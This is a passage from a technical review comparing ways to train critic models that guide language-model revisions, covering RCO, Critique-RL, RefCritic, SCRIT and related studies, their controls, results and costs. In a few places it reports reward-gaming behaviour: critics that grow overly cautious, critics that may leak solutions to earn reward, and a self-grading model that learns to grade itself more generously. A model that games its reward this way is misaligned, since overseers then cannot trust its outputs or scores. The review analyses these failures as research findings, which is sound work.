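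*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* compares rewarding a critic for well-written critiques with rewarding it for critiques that lead to better revisions. In its method, refinement-oriented critique optimisation (RCO), the critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the generator writes five revisions from each one. A judge model compares every revision with the original answer, in both orders. A critique's reward is the share of comparisons its revisions win, with ties counting as half. In the alternative, the same judge picks the better of two critiques, and the critic trains on that preference with DPO.

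With Llama 3 8B as the untrained critic, revisions scored 75.8% on this measure. Training the critic on the judge's preferred critiques lowered the score to 72.9%, about the same as when the generators revised without a critique (72.6%). Training it with RCO raised the score to 84.3%. Human evaluators preferred RCO's critiques to those of the other trained critic by 38.0% to 29.5%, and preferred the resulting revisions by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27.0%. The other critic tended to give thorough analysis but was vague about what to change.

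The 72.6% also points to a weakness in rewarding critiques for better revisions, because a generator can earn most of the reward without a critique's help. Comparing several critiques of the same answer, as GRPO does, cancels out this unaided improvement on average. A revision can still turn out well by chance, for reasons unrelated to the critique, and RCO reduces this effect by averaging over five revisions.

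*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a different problem on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. It first rewarded a critic whenever the revised answer was right, but the critic became too cautious. It spoiled fewer right answers but hardly improved at correcting wrong ones. Rewarding the change in correctness had the same effect. *Critique-RL* then gave a full point for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a right one. This critic corrected more errors but remained prone to spoiling right answers.

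With each of these rewards, the critic became better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other. Xi and colleagues suggest this happened because none of the rewards depended on whether the critic's verdict was correct.

### Training a critic for one generator

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tried to reward only improvements that the critique caused. They worked on creative writing and research reports, where no program can check the answer.

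They first tested untrained critics on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a writing benchmark. In five pairings, they replaced an 8B critic with a 32B or 70B one and kept the first answer and the reviser the same. A judge model rated the larger critics' critiques 0.10 to 0.33 points higher out of 10. On average, the revisers did not follow these critiques more closely, and the revised answers improved by only 0.02 to 0.15 points more. Using a larger reviser with the same critique added 0.31 to 0.56 points. This fits Cupiał and colleagues' finding that the generator matters more than the critic.

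One published case suggests why a better-rated critique may not help. The task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and plot. The 8B critic's critique listed a few local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a larger part, and the 8B reviser made most of them. The 32B critic's critique outlined a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. This critique was rated higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the reviser carried out only isolated parts of it. The researchers selected this case because it showed the pattern, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

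They then trained a critic as follows:

1. The generator, Qwen3 8B, answers a request.
2. The critic, which starts as another copy of Qwen3 8B, writes four critiques of the answer.
3. The generator revises the same answer four times, once after each critique.
4. A judge, GPT-OSS 120B, reads the request, the answer, the critique and the revision together. It rates whether the critique is sound, whether the revision follows it, whether the targeted fault improved, and whether both keep to the request.
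5. The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore, and the critic trains on these scores with GRPO.

The researchers then used the trained critic to make revision data. The generator revised its answers in response to the critiques, and a judge that could not see the critiques compared each revision with the first answer. The researchers sampled 6,000 of the revisions the judge preferred, paired each with its first answer, and trained the generator on these pairs with DPO to produce a student model. They repeated this with critics trained on other rewards and with GPT-OSS 120B without critic training, using the same number of pairs for each student.

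The table gives WritingBench scores out of 100. The column for revised answers includes every revision, whether or not the judge preferred it. A dash means the researchers trained no student in that condition.

| What the reviser received | Revised answers | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| *First answers, for comparison* | 72.33 | 72.33 |
| No critique | 73.30 | – |
| The same generic critique every time | 73.34 | – |
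| The TAIScore critic's critiques, shuffled between examples | 72.88 | – |
| Critiques from the untrained 120B model | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| Critiques from an 8B critic rewarded for well-rated critiques | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| Critiques from an 8B critic rewarded for better revisions | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| Critiques from an 8B critic rewarded with TAIScore | 75.11 | 75.96 |

The judge in step 4 never sees what the generator would have written without the critique, so its score is only an estimate of the critique's effect. The control conditions measure that effect. Revising with no critique added 0.97 points, so only about 0.5 of the 1.49 points gained with the untrained 120B critic depended on its advice, compared with about 1.8 of the 2.78 points gained with the trained critic. Shuffling the trained critic's critiques between examples cut the gain to 0.55, so it had not just learned a tone that encourages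 better revision.

A larger critic can help about as much as training did in this case, at least for some models. In the experiment on critic size, replacing an 8B Llama critic with a 70B one produced the largest extra gain, 0.15 points on a 10-point scale. That would be 1.5 points on the 100-point scale used here, slightly more than the trained critic's lead of 1.29 over the 120B model.

The lead over the 120B critic shrank to 0.55 points when measured in the trained students. One likely reason is that the judge had removed failed revisions before training, which helps a worse critic more. The standard deviations, at most 0.14, measure variation across repeated answers from one trained student, not across training runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

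The difference was clearer to human annotators. Three of them compared the two students' answers to 50 WritingBench requests without knowing which student wrote which. The majority preferred the TAIScore critic's student on 35 requests and the 120B critic's student on 7. On research reports, the TAIScore critic's student covered 75.21% of the expected key points and the 120B critic's student covered 73.46%, compared with 71.93% before training. On one of the two other writing tests, the difference between the students was well within the variation between repeated answers.

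The trained critic's advantage came from training, not from a different developer, architecture or set of pretraining data, because it began as a copy of the generator. But a far larger model, GPT-OSS, supplied the reward, and the critic may have learned some of that model's standards through its scores. Those standards were not unique to GPT-OSS. When Claude Opus 4.8 scored 800 of the revisions with the same instructions, the two judges agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that neither rated as a tie.

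Kim, Khalifa and colleagues did not test having the untrained 8B model criticise its own answers and then train on the revisions. They report how its critiques compared with those of a 32B model, but not how much they improved the answers. The results therefore show that a trained copy can beat a much larger untrained critic, but not how much better it is than ordinary self-critique. They also trained no student on revisions made without a critique, so part of even the best student's gain might have come from revision and filtering alone.

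They also tested whether a critic has to be trained with the generator it will later critique. They trained three critics from the same copy of Qwen3 8B, each with a different generator, then used each critic to make revision data for Qwen3 8B.

| Generator used to train the critic | Qwen3 8B student's score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.62 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.96 |

The matched critic did best. Surprisingly, both mismatched critics produced worse students than the untrained 120B model did (75.41). A developer who trains a critic with one generator and reuses it with another may therefore lose the whole advantage over a large off-the-shelf critic. The generators used to train the mismatched critics were also smaller and weaker than Qwen3 8B, so those critics may have learned to ask for changes that were too easy.

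### Critics for questions with right answers

In mathematics, a program can check both the verdict and the revision, so the reward needs no judge model. Xi and colleagues solved the problem of cautious and aggressive critics by training in two stages. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward only for correct verdicts. In the second, it earns a point when the revision is right and a smaller bonus for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic.

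The generator and the critic started from the same pretrained model, and each was fine-tuned for its job. With Qwen2.5 7B, the generator solved 45.7% of the competition problems in MATH at its first attempt. Revision after critiques from the fine-tuned critic raised this to 51.8%, and training the critic with reinforcement learning raised it to 58.4%. Reinforcement learning also raised the share of the critic's verdicts that were correct from 67.6% to 85.2%. On AQuA, a multiple-choice test, revision with the fine-tuned critic lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 59.5%, while revision with the critic trained by reinforcement learning raised it to 65.8%.

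Both stages improved accuracy after revision. For a 3B model on MATH, it was 44.2% with the fine-tuned critic, 45.9% after the verdict stage, and 48.6% after both stages. Skipping the verdict stage gave 47.6%.

A developer could instead train the generator itself. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model directly with reinforcement learning, it reached 49.8% on MATH. That model answers in one call, while the critic's method takes three (answer, critique and revision), but a majority vote over three answers only reached 52.4%. SCoRe, a method that trains a model to correct itself, came much closer to the critic's result, at 56.5%. All these figures measure answers at the time of use, since the generator in Critique-RL stays fixed and no student learns from the revisions.

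RefCritic's full method follows its fine-tuning with a similar combination of rewards:

$$R = [\text{verdict correct}] + \lambda \cdot (\text{share of 8 revisions that are right})$$

The last term counts only when the first answer was wrong and the critic rejected it. The critic therefore gets no extra reward when the generator repeats an answer that was already right, which removes one incentive for excessive caution. Training starts with $\lambda = 0$, so only the verdict affects the reward, and later switches to $\lambda = 1$.

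Revising with this critic's advice raised Qwen2.5 14B's score on the 2025 AIME from 14.4% to 21.2%. The score after revision was already 18.5% before $\lambda$ changed, and extra training explains some of the later rise. When Tang, Xiang and colleagues continued to reward only the verdict, the score still rose to 19.6%, so the reward for revisions added about 1.6 points. The same change helped the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen 14B less. Its score rose from 55.1% to 56.3% on the 2025 AIME but fell from 73.5% to 72.8% on the 2024 AIME.

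A critic would also earn reward for solving the problem and giving the generator the solution. The researchers filtered the initial fine-tuning data to remove critiques that risked leaking a solution, but the reward formula contains no such check. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen2.5 critic's output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, while the generator stayed the same. The critic had learned to work through a problem at greater length than the generator, and some of the improvement may come from that extra work.

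The R1-based RefCritic also helped larger models, including the 32B reasoning model QwQ, by filtering their answers. QwQ answered each problem 32 times, the critic discarded the answers it judged wrong, and the most common remaining answer was chosen. This method beat a plain majority vote by 1.5 percentage points and a vote filtered by QwQ's own critiques by 1.1. A smaller trained critic can therefore judge a stronger model's work better than that model does, but the result doesn't show that the stronger model would revise better with the critic's advice.

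The table collects the main results. The studies use different models, tests and comparison critics, so the sizes of the gains cannot be compared between rows.

| Study | What the critic earns a reward for | Test | Revised answers, comparison critic | Revised answers, trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Khalifa and colleagues | A fault found, followed and fixed, as scored by a judge | WritingBench | 73.8 (untrained 120B model) | 75.1 |
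| *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* | Revisions that a judge prefers | MATH | 25.4% (same model, untrained) | 32.3% |
| Xi and colleagues | Correct verdicts, then also right revisions | MATH | 51.8% (same model, fine-tuned only) | 58.4% |
| Tang, Xiang and colleagues | Correct verdicts, then also right revisions | AIME 2025 | 14.5% (same model, untrained) | 21.2% |

Training did not always make up for size. With the 8B critic trained with RCO, 32.3% of answers on MATH were right, compared with 36.9% with a Llama 3 70B critic that had not been trained for critique. Across all five kinds of task in that study, including dialogue and summaries, however, a judge slightly favoured revisions guided by the trained 8B critic. Critics trained on mathematics also transferred unevenly to other subjects. RefCritic raised the reasoning model's score from 51.0% to 54.1% on programming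 problems, but only from 58.7% to 59.3% on GPQA's science questions.

These results fit the idea that training mostly teaches a critic to use and express what it already knows. If so, training should help most when the critic can already recognize the faults but has difficulty giving advice that the reviser can follow. These rewards do little to help a critic that lacks a fact or cannot do the mathematics.

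### Training a model to criticise itself

A developer can also train the generator itself as a critic, so that the same model answers, criticises and revises. The first obstacle is finding good critiques to train on. When Tang, Li and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 72B to criticise solutions to mathematics problems, it often approved wrong steps, which they call rubber-stamping. Training the model on such critiques could reinforce this tendency.

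SCRIT shows the model a correct reference solution while the model writes training critiques. The model first works out the key ideas in the reference, then checks the solution it is critiquing step by step, and finally writes a corrected version. The same model checks the correction, and SCRIT keeps the critique only if the correction passes. About half of 665,000 critiques passed. The model then trained on a balanced set of 170,000 critiques with the references removed, so that it would learn to critique solutions without them.

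Training on critiques worked better when they were written with a reference. The researchers measured how often the model produced a right answer after criticising a solution. The untrained model scored 53.0%. Training on critiques written without a reference raised this to 55.1%, and training on critiques written with one raised it to 58.3%. They also had the model insert errors into correct solutions, much as people had done for CriticGPT. That lowered the score to 49.0%, because the model's errors were simple and repetitive.

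Even with the reference, the model sometimes approved every step and then abruptly declared the final answer wrong, evidently because it could see that the answer differed from the reference. The check on the correction filters out some of these cases, but it relies on the model's judgement without the reference, which is the same judgement that produced the rubber-stamping.

The model also became much better at criticising other models' solutions than its own. The table compares it with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini on the same solutions.

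| Solutions to criticise | Before SCRIT | After SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately incorrect | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| A balance of right and wrong | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B's own | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |

SCRIT closed 87% of the gap to o1-mini on deliberately incorrect solutions and 29% on the model's own. The model's own solutions left less room for improvement, but that explains only part of the difference. MMLU-STEM, one of the eight tests, accounts for most of the 1.2-point gain on the model's own solutions, and scores on two others fell. The training solutions came from seven other models, so the model got little direct practice with its own mistakes. One would expect a smaller gain on its own solutions if shared blind spots survive training, although the experiment was not designed to test that.

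*Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took its critiques from stronger models. It started with the 7B and 32B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen, which are reasoning models. When asked to critique their own solutions, they wrote an informative critique in 0% and 8.5% of cases, respectively. The ability to write "wait" and reconsider partway through a solution evidently did not carry over to reviewing a finished one.

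The training set has 1,730 examples. In the critique examples, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B wrote the first solutions, the critiques and the revisions, and the critic's prompt included whether the solution was right. The smaller models trained on these critiques and revisions, along with some ordinary solutions. After training, each model criticises its own solution and tries again until it accepts the answer or reaches a limit.

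Training the 7B model as a critic raised its average over five tests from 51.1% to 61.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems raised it only to 53.9%. Part of that 8-point advantage is suspect because it comes from GPQA, where the model scored 44.4% after critic training and 24.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. GPQA questions have four options, so 24.2% is no better than guessing and suggests that many answers were unfinished or unreadable. Without GPQA, the advantage is 4.9 points.

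Most of the improvement in mathematics came from using the critiques. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B model's first answers were right 57.3% of the time, compared with 57.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. One round of self-critique raised this to 62.7%, and three rounds raised it to 66.5%. The 32B model's first answers improved more, from 74.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 77.7%. Training a small model as a critic may therefore help little unless the developer also lets it revise its answers, either in use or to produce new training data.

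A Double-Checker model critiques its own work when in use, but it was trained on critiques from much stronger models. SCRIT trains the model on its own critiques instead, though it needs problems with known answers. Both methods give the model practice at noticing errors, which Tsui found lacking in ordinary fine-tuning data.

### Training on current outputs

A critic trained only once can fall behind as the student improves, because the student stops making some mistakes and can follow advice that was previously too hard. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained their critic and student in turn for three rounds. In each round, they trained the critic on the current student's answers, then trained the student on revisions guided by the updated critic.

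The final student scored 76.72 on WritingBench, compared with 75.96 when the critic and then the student each trained in a single stage on the same total amount of data. Annotators preferred the final student's answers on 36 of 50 requests and the single-stage student's on 5. But the final student also learned from revisions of its recent answers over three rounds, while the single-stage student learned only from revisions of the original model's answers. A fair test of the critic's updates would need a comparison with a student trained in three rounds with a fixed critic, which the researchers did not include.

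Other methods train the critic repeatedly without changing the generator. A second run through both stages of Critique-RL raised the 3B model's score on MATH from 48.6% to 51.0%. The generator stayed fixed, so the gain came from more training of the critic. SCRIT's critic also improved over three rounds, though each round started from the same collection of solutions by other models and so had the same mistakes to study.

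In self-play, one model would write answers, criticise them and continually learn from the results. It would practise on the mistakes it currently makes, but something still has to supply the reward. If the changing model grades itself, it can learn to grade more generously, as happened in *Soft-SVeRL*. A fixed judge prevents this, and it may not need to be stronger than the critic. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* reports a version of RCO in which the original Llama 3 8B judged revisions based on its own critiques. The critic trained on these judgements did about as well as critics trained with stronger judges.

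## Which critic produces the better student when all else is equal?

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues did not train a student on ordinary self-critiques, and many other studies of critics don't train a student. To learn whether self-critique or a separate critic produces better revision data, someone has to train two students that differ only in which model wrote the critiques.

### What a fair test holds fixed

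In the simplest version, model A answers a set of requests once. Model A and an outside model B each criticise every answer. Model A then revises each original answer twice, once using its own critique and once using B's, and a separate student trains on each set of revisions. The table lists what must be the same for both students and the false conclusion that each difference could lead to.

| Keep the same | False conclusion if it differs |
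|---|---|
| Requests | A critic seems better because its requests were easier |
| First answers | A critic seems better because the faults it faced were easier to repair |
| What the critic sees | A critic seems good at finding faults because it had the correct answer |
| Reviser | The critique gets credit for what a stronger reviser knows |
| Filter | A critic seems reliable because a stricter filter removed its failures |
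| Number of examples | The critiques seem better because one student trained on more data |
| Compute | A critic seems more perceptive because it had longer to reason or more attempts |
| Tuning of prompts and training settings | A critic seems worse because the settings suited the other one |
| Evaluator, unrelated to either critic | A student seems better because it learned the tastes of the model that marks it |

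The test also needs two controls. In one, a student trains on answers that model A revised without any critique. Without this control, a developer could credit both critics with gains that come from rewriting and filtering alone.

In the other control, the reviser receives a critique of some unrelated answer. This mismatched critique has the critic's usual tone, length and format but no relevant content. Without this condition, a developer could conclude that a critic finds more faults when its long, confident comments merely prompt more thorough rewriting. If $S$ is a student's score, the value of what critic $c$ actually points out is

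$$S_{c,\,\text{matched}} - S_{c,\,\text{mismatched}}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose the self-critic's student scores 65% with matched critiques and 63.5% with mismatched ones, while the outside critic's student scores 68% and 65.5%. With matched critiques, the outside critic's student leads by 3 points. The content of the critiques adds 2.5 points for the outside critic and 1.5 for the self-critic, so better criticism accounts for only 1 point of that lead.

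Two of the requirements in the table can conflict. Suppose model A gets 1,000 answers wrong, and a filter keeps only correct revisions. The self-critic leads to 300 correct revisions and the outside critic to 500, with 250 requests in common. There are three ways to build the training sets:

- Train on everything that passes. This measures what each critic gets out of the same requests, but one student sees 200 more examples.
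- Train on 300 examples from each critic. The numbers are equal, but the outside critic loses the benefit of having repaired more answers.
- Train on the 250 requests that both critics repaired. Only the text of the revisions differs, but the comparison leaves out every request where one critic succeeded and the other failed.

A developer who is choosing a critic mostly needs the result of training on everything. The other two versions help to explain it.

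Filtering revisions against an answer key removes the wrong answers that a critic missed. These include errors caused by blind spots that the critic shares with the model that wrote the answer, and such blind spots are the main reason to expect a separate critic to help. A comparison that uses this filter may therefore show little difference between critics, even if the difference would be large on tasks without an answer key.

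Small tests can easily miss a real difference. If two students each solve about 60% of $n$ test questions, and we treat their results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

If two students, one trained with each kind of critic, answer separate sets of 300 questions and score near 50%, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4 percentage points, so the test could not reliably detect a true advantage of 2 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 4,800 questions per student. Giving both students the same questions usually reduces it too, because they tend to get the same questions right. Training runs also vary, so each condition needs several runs.

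On-policy training cannot keep everything except the critic equal. After the first update, the two students write different answers, so their critics no longer comment on the same text. The self-critic also changes during training because it has the student's weights. A researcher could separate the effect of this change from the effect of which model is the critic by adding a third student whose critiques come from a frozen copy of the starting model.

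### Self-written feedback against GPT-5 mini

At least two experiments have trained students with both self-written and outside critiques. In one, the logic-puzzle experiment in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Olmo 3 7B did about equally well with its own critiques and with GPT-5 mini's.

The other is in an appendix to *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, a study of how models learn new tasks without losing existing abilities. It measures *acquisition*, the gain in accuracy on the new task, and *retention*, the average change on five general benchmarks covering common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following. A negative retention score means the model has forgotten something.

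Both are necessary because students that learn a task equally well can forget very different amounts. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B after training on multiple-choice chemistry questions with worked reference responses. Each row gives the run with the highest acquisition among the settings tried.

| Training method | Acquisition | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the reference responses | +36 points | −5.7 points |
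| Self-distillation, forward KL | +36 points | −2.4 points |
| Self-distillation, reverse KL | +36 points | −0.1 points |

In both self-distillation rows, a teaching copy of the student read the reference response. Forward and reverse KL are two ways to measure how far the student's predictions are from the copy's. Training with forward KL raises the student's probability for every token to which the copy gives a high probability. Reverse KL focuses training on tokens the student already gives some probability, so it tends to change the model less.

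The appendix replaces the reference response in the teaching copy's context with feedback:

1. The student answers a question.
2. A feedback writer reads the question, the student's answer and the reference response, and writes a few short instructions. The writer is either GPT-5 mini or the student itself with its current weights.
3. The teaching copy reads the question and the feedback, but not the reference response.
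4. Training moves the student's predictions on its own answer towards those of the teaching copy.

On chemistry, the better kind of KL depended on which model wrote the feedback. With GPT-5 mini's feedback, switching from reverse to forward KL lowered both acquisition and retention. With the student's own feedback, at the best settings, the same switch raised acquisition to about the 36 points that ordinary fine-tuning reached, without lowering retention. A researcher who tested only one kind of KL could therefore get a misleading ranking of the two feedback sources.

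The teaching copy can stay frozen or follow the student as it trains. With feedback from either critic, a frozen copy worked best on chemistry, and the copy that followed the student fastest left it less accurate than before training. With the full reference response, how much the student learned hardly depended on this setting. Critiques may therefore need more careful tuning than reference responses, and a comparison at one arbitrary setting could make either critic look harmful.

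These results do not support the idea that a stronger outside writer is necessary, but they do not establish that self-feedback is better. The paper uses the experiment to check its conclusions about training settings and does not rank the writers. It shows the feedback results as curves averaged over only two runs per setting. The prompts also differed. GPT-5 mini could write up to three instructions in 120 words, and the student up to two in 80. GPT-5 mini's prompt also asked it to identify the relevant step or constraint and not to demand a different method without reason.

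A more basic limitation is that both writers saw the reference response, so neither had to work out what was wrong without help, and the student did not need to know any chemistry that the reference contained. The experiment with Olmo has the same limitation. Both tests suggest that a model can turn a reference into useful feedback for itself, but they provide little evidence about a critic that has only the question and the answer it is critiquing.

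On chemistry, self-feedback also did no better than the reference response itself, which gave a gain of 36 points. A developer who has reference responses with worked solutions would need another reason to turn them into critiques.

A reference can also mislead the feedback writer. In one published chemistry example, the reference response miscalculates a molar mass as 389.52 g/mol but still reaches the correct option, 387.5, by picking the closest one. A writer that compares the student's steps with this reference could object to correct arithmetic.

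The researchers also tried arithmetic in base nine without telling the student about the convention. The expected answer to 12 − 4 is then 7, because "12" in base nine means eleven. They completed the self-feedback runs on this task but not the runs with GPT-5 mini. Preliminary runs with GPT-5 mini gained little accuracy. The model also had trouble accepting the base-nine references, even though its prompt told it to respect unusual conventions, and this made its reasoning much longer and the experiment too expensive. A more capable critic may be more likely to apply the usual rules when the task calls for different ones.

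### Other training comparisons

The largest gains from outside critiques come from *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, in which the much larger Qwen3 235B comments on answers by Llama 3.1 8B. One method uses Llama's second answers to improve its first attempts. Another trains Llama to predict the comments, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers. At test time, Llama receives no comments and answers once.

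| Training method | Logic puzzles | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% |
| Reinforcement learning from a right-or-wrong reward | 37.3% | 52.6% |
| Learning from second answers | 80.2% | 54.8% |
| Learning to predict the comments | 88.0% | 56.7% |

The gains over plain reinforcement learning are large on the puzzles and modest in mathematics. The researchers also replaced each comment with a sentence giving only the verdict, correct or incorrect. Students that learned from second answers then did worse, so the verdict alone does not explain the improvement.

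But a comment from a model nearly 30 times larger can contain the solution. In one published example, Llama answers that no route through a grid exists, and the critic lists every square on a valid route. In another, Llama adds two numbers incorrectly, and the critic supplies the correct total, which is the final answer. The critic was told to give concrete hints but was not told to avoid giving solutions. Learning to predict the comments also makes the student imitate the larger model's text directly.

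The main comparison shows that a strong model's critiques can be very good training data. Because no student in it trained on self-written critiques, it leaves open how much of the benefit would remain if Llama had written the critiques itself.

*Recursive Introspection* (2024) compares a model's own improved answers with a stronger model's as training data, but neither model writes critiques. The training teaches a model to improve its answer over several attempts. The improved answers come either from the stronger model or from choosing the best of 16 answers by the model itself. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B scored 39.0% before training, with the final answer decided by majority vote over five attempts. One round of training raised this to 59.2% with the stronger model's answers and to 39.5% with its own.

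That large advantage from outside help did not extend to the students' first attempts, which were right 35.3% of the time after training on the stronger model's answers and 36.8% after training on Mistral's own. The stronger model's answers mainly helped Mistral improve over later attempts, which would not benefit a student that answers only once.

Training on its own answers worked much better for Llama 3 8B than for Mistral. After training on the best of its answers, Llama's score rose from 45.3% to 65.6% on the first attempt and from 52.5% to 73.8% over five attempts. Before training, a majority vote over five of its answers was right 69.7% of the time, versus 49.4% for Mistral, so Llama probably had more good answers to learn from. Selecting the best answer required a reward signal in both cases.

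In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained small models on critiques the models had written themselves. They gave each model a wrong solution alongside a correct one and had it explain the errors step by step. They kept a critique only if it had the required format, ended with the right answer and led the model to a correct revision. For Gemma 7B, 4,623 of 52,669 critiques passed. They then trained each model to write a critique and a revision without access to the correct solution.

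This training worked, provided something other than Gemma identified the wrong answers. Gemma's first answers on GSM8K were right 36.3% of the time. When the researchers told it which answers were wrong, revision raised this to 47.4% with the trained model and 37.7% with the untrained one. When a copy of Gemma fine-tuned as a verifier chose which answers to revise, the trained model reached only 36.7%. It reached 42.5% when GPT-4 chose.

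This experiment used GPT-4 at test time, so it does not compare two sources of training data, but it does illustrate the danger of tuning one critic more carefully than another. In a related test with Llama 2 13B, GPT-3.5 had a higher F1 score than the model's own verifier (59.7 against 47.3). But letting GPT-3.5 choose what to revise lowered accuracy from 42.7% to 31.5%, while using the model's own verifier gave 42.8%. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues had set a confidence threshold for the model's own verifier, so that it triggered a revision only when one was likely to help.

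These models are old, and newer ones may be better at verifying their own solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training in verification makes even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately. Training them only to generate solutions improved their judgment little and sometimes made it worse.

The table compares the designs. The scores come from different tests and models, so they are comparable only within a row.

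| Study | Source of the help | Result | Main missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Disentangling Self-Distillation* | Feedback from GPT-5 mini or the student; both saw the reference | Chemistry: no clear winner | Critics without the reference; identical prompts |
| *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* | Critiques from GPT-5 mini or the student; both saw the solution | Logic puzzles: 60.6% and 59.3% | Critics without the solution; a larger test |
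| Kim, Khalifa and colleagues | Critiques from a trained 8B or an untrained 120B model | WritingBench: 75.96 and 75.41 | Students trained on ordinary self-critique or on revisions without critique |
| *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* | Comments from a 235B model, or a reward only | Logic puzzles: up to 88.0%, and 37.3% | Self-written comments; a check for leaked solutions |
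| *Recursive Introspection* | Answers from a stronger model or from the student | Mistral 7B over five attempts: 59.2% and 39.5% | Any written critique |
| Zhang and colleagues | Self-written critiques in training; GPT-4 or a self-verifier in use | Gemma 7B: 42.5% and 36.7% | A student trained on outside critiques |

A separate critic seems to help most where it could supply correct answers. In the two experiments that gave both critics the correct answer, a stronger critic brought little or no clear benefit. This suggests that much of a separate critic's value for training comes from the correct answers it supplies, and less from how well it explains errors, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

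### Harmlessness and written principles

All of these experiments concern reasoning, science questions or writing. Bai and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues worked with written principles about harm, but they used only self-critique.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the constitutional procedure with a small open model, Llama 3 8B. The model first trained on instruction-following examples written by GPT-4. It then criticised and revised its own answers, and was fine-tuned on about 10,000 of the revisions. In a second stage, GPT-4o compared pairs of the model's answers, and the model trained on about 5,000 of the resulting preferences with DPO.

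| Measure | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn (out of 10) | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn (out of 10) | 5.28 | 4.28 |

The model became considerably less harmful but also less helpful on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Most of the loss was in the second turn. Each fine-tuning example paired a single question with a revised answer, which may have weakened the model's ability to continue a conversation.

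Zhang measured the model only after both stages, so the results cannot show how much of the change came from self-critique and how much came from the second stage, in which an outside model, GPT-4o, chose the preferences. Zhang also did not train a student on revisions made without a critique, although Bai and colleagues had found that critiques made little difference to the harmlessness of a large model's revisions.

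The trained model also sometimes ended an answer by repeating polite closing sentences over and over, with smiley faces. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis. The critique instructions were about harm, so they didn't direct the critic to look for this fault, and the student learned it.

Zhang suggests that a more advanced model should check and clean the revisions before training, but did not test this. A separate critic might well have noticed the emojis, but a simple program could also have removed them, and so might self-critique if told to look for repetition. The failure shows the problem with a critique that covers only one kind of fault, and is little evidence about whether the critic should be a different model. Zhang also concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, though the experiment tested only one model size.

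A fair test for written principles would also need to measure more than harmful answers, because a student that refuses every request would score perfectly on attacks but be useless. *C3AI* (2025) provides a framework for checking how well a fine-tuned model follows the individual principles in its constitution. This could show, for example, that one critic produces a student that avoids insults but ignores a principle about privacy.

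Neither Bai and colleagues nor Zhang compared self-critique with an outside critic, so any claim that one produces a more harmless student is extrapolated from results on reasoning and writing. Those results may not transfer to harmlessness. A principle often specifies what kind of fault to look for, which could reduce the advantage of an outside critic that is better at finding errors. But a generator and its self-critic may make the same mistakes about what is harmful. An outside critic could correct those mistakes, or it could apply its own developer's standards instead. GPT-5 mini's trouble with base nine suggests that a critic may fail to apply an unfamiliar rule even when explicitly instructed to.

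A small change to Zhang's procedure would test this directly. A researcher could keep the same questions, first answers, principles and reviser, replace the critic for one group of students, and measure the students' harmlessness and helpfulness before training them on GPT-4o's preferences.

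## What does a separate critic cost?

Replacing the critic in a procedure like Zhang's takes little computing. For a typical job of 100,000 examples, the critiques cost about $20 to $1,800, depending on the model. A developer may have bigger problems if it has to train the critic, needs permission to use the critic's output, or trains on the critic's mistakes.

### A budget for 100,000 examples

Suppose there are 100,000 requests, and each request has 200 tokens, each answer 500 and each critique 300. The critic reads 100,000 × (200 + 500) = 70 million tokens and writes 30 million. A self-critic reads and writes the same number, so a separate critic adds only the difference in price between the models, the memory for a second model and some computation that a self-critic could have reused.

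Providers charge separately for tokens read (input) and written (output). The table uses rates from DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing*, which the cloud company last verified on December 1, 2026.

| Critic | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 100,000 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B (small, open) | $0.20 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small, closed) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $22 |
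| Kimi K3.1 Pro (large, open) | $2.00 | $10.00 | $440 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra (leading, closed) | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1,760 |

The developers' own price lists, Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, give the same rates for the two leading models. Anthropic halves its rates for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate reply, so Fable 5.2 would cost $880. Having Ministral write and revise the answers would add $44, for a total of $64 with self-critique and $924 or $1,804 with a leading closed critic.

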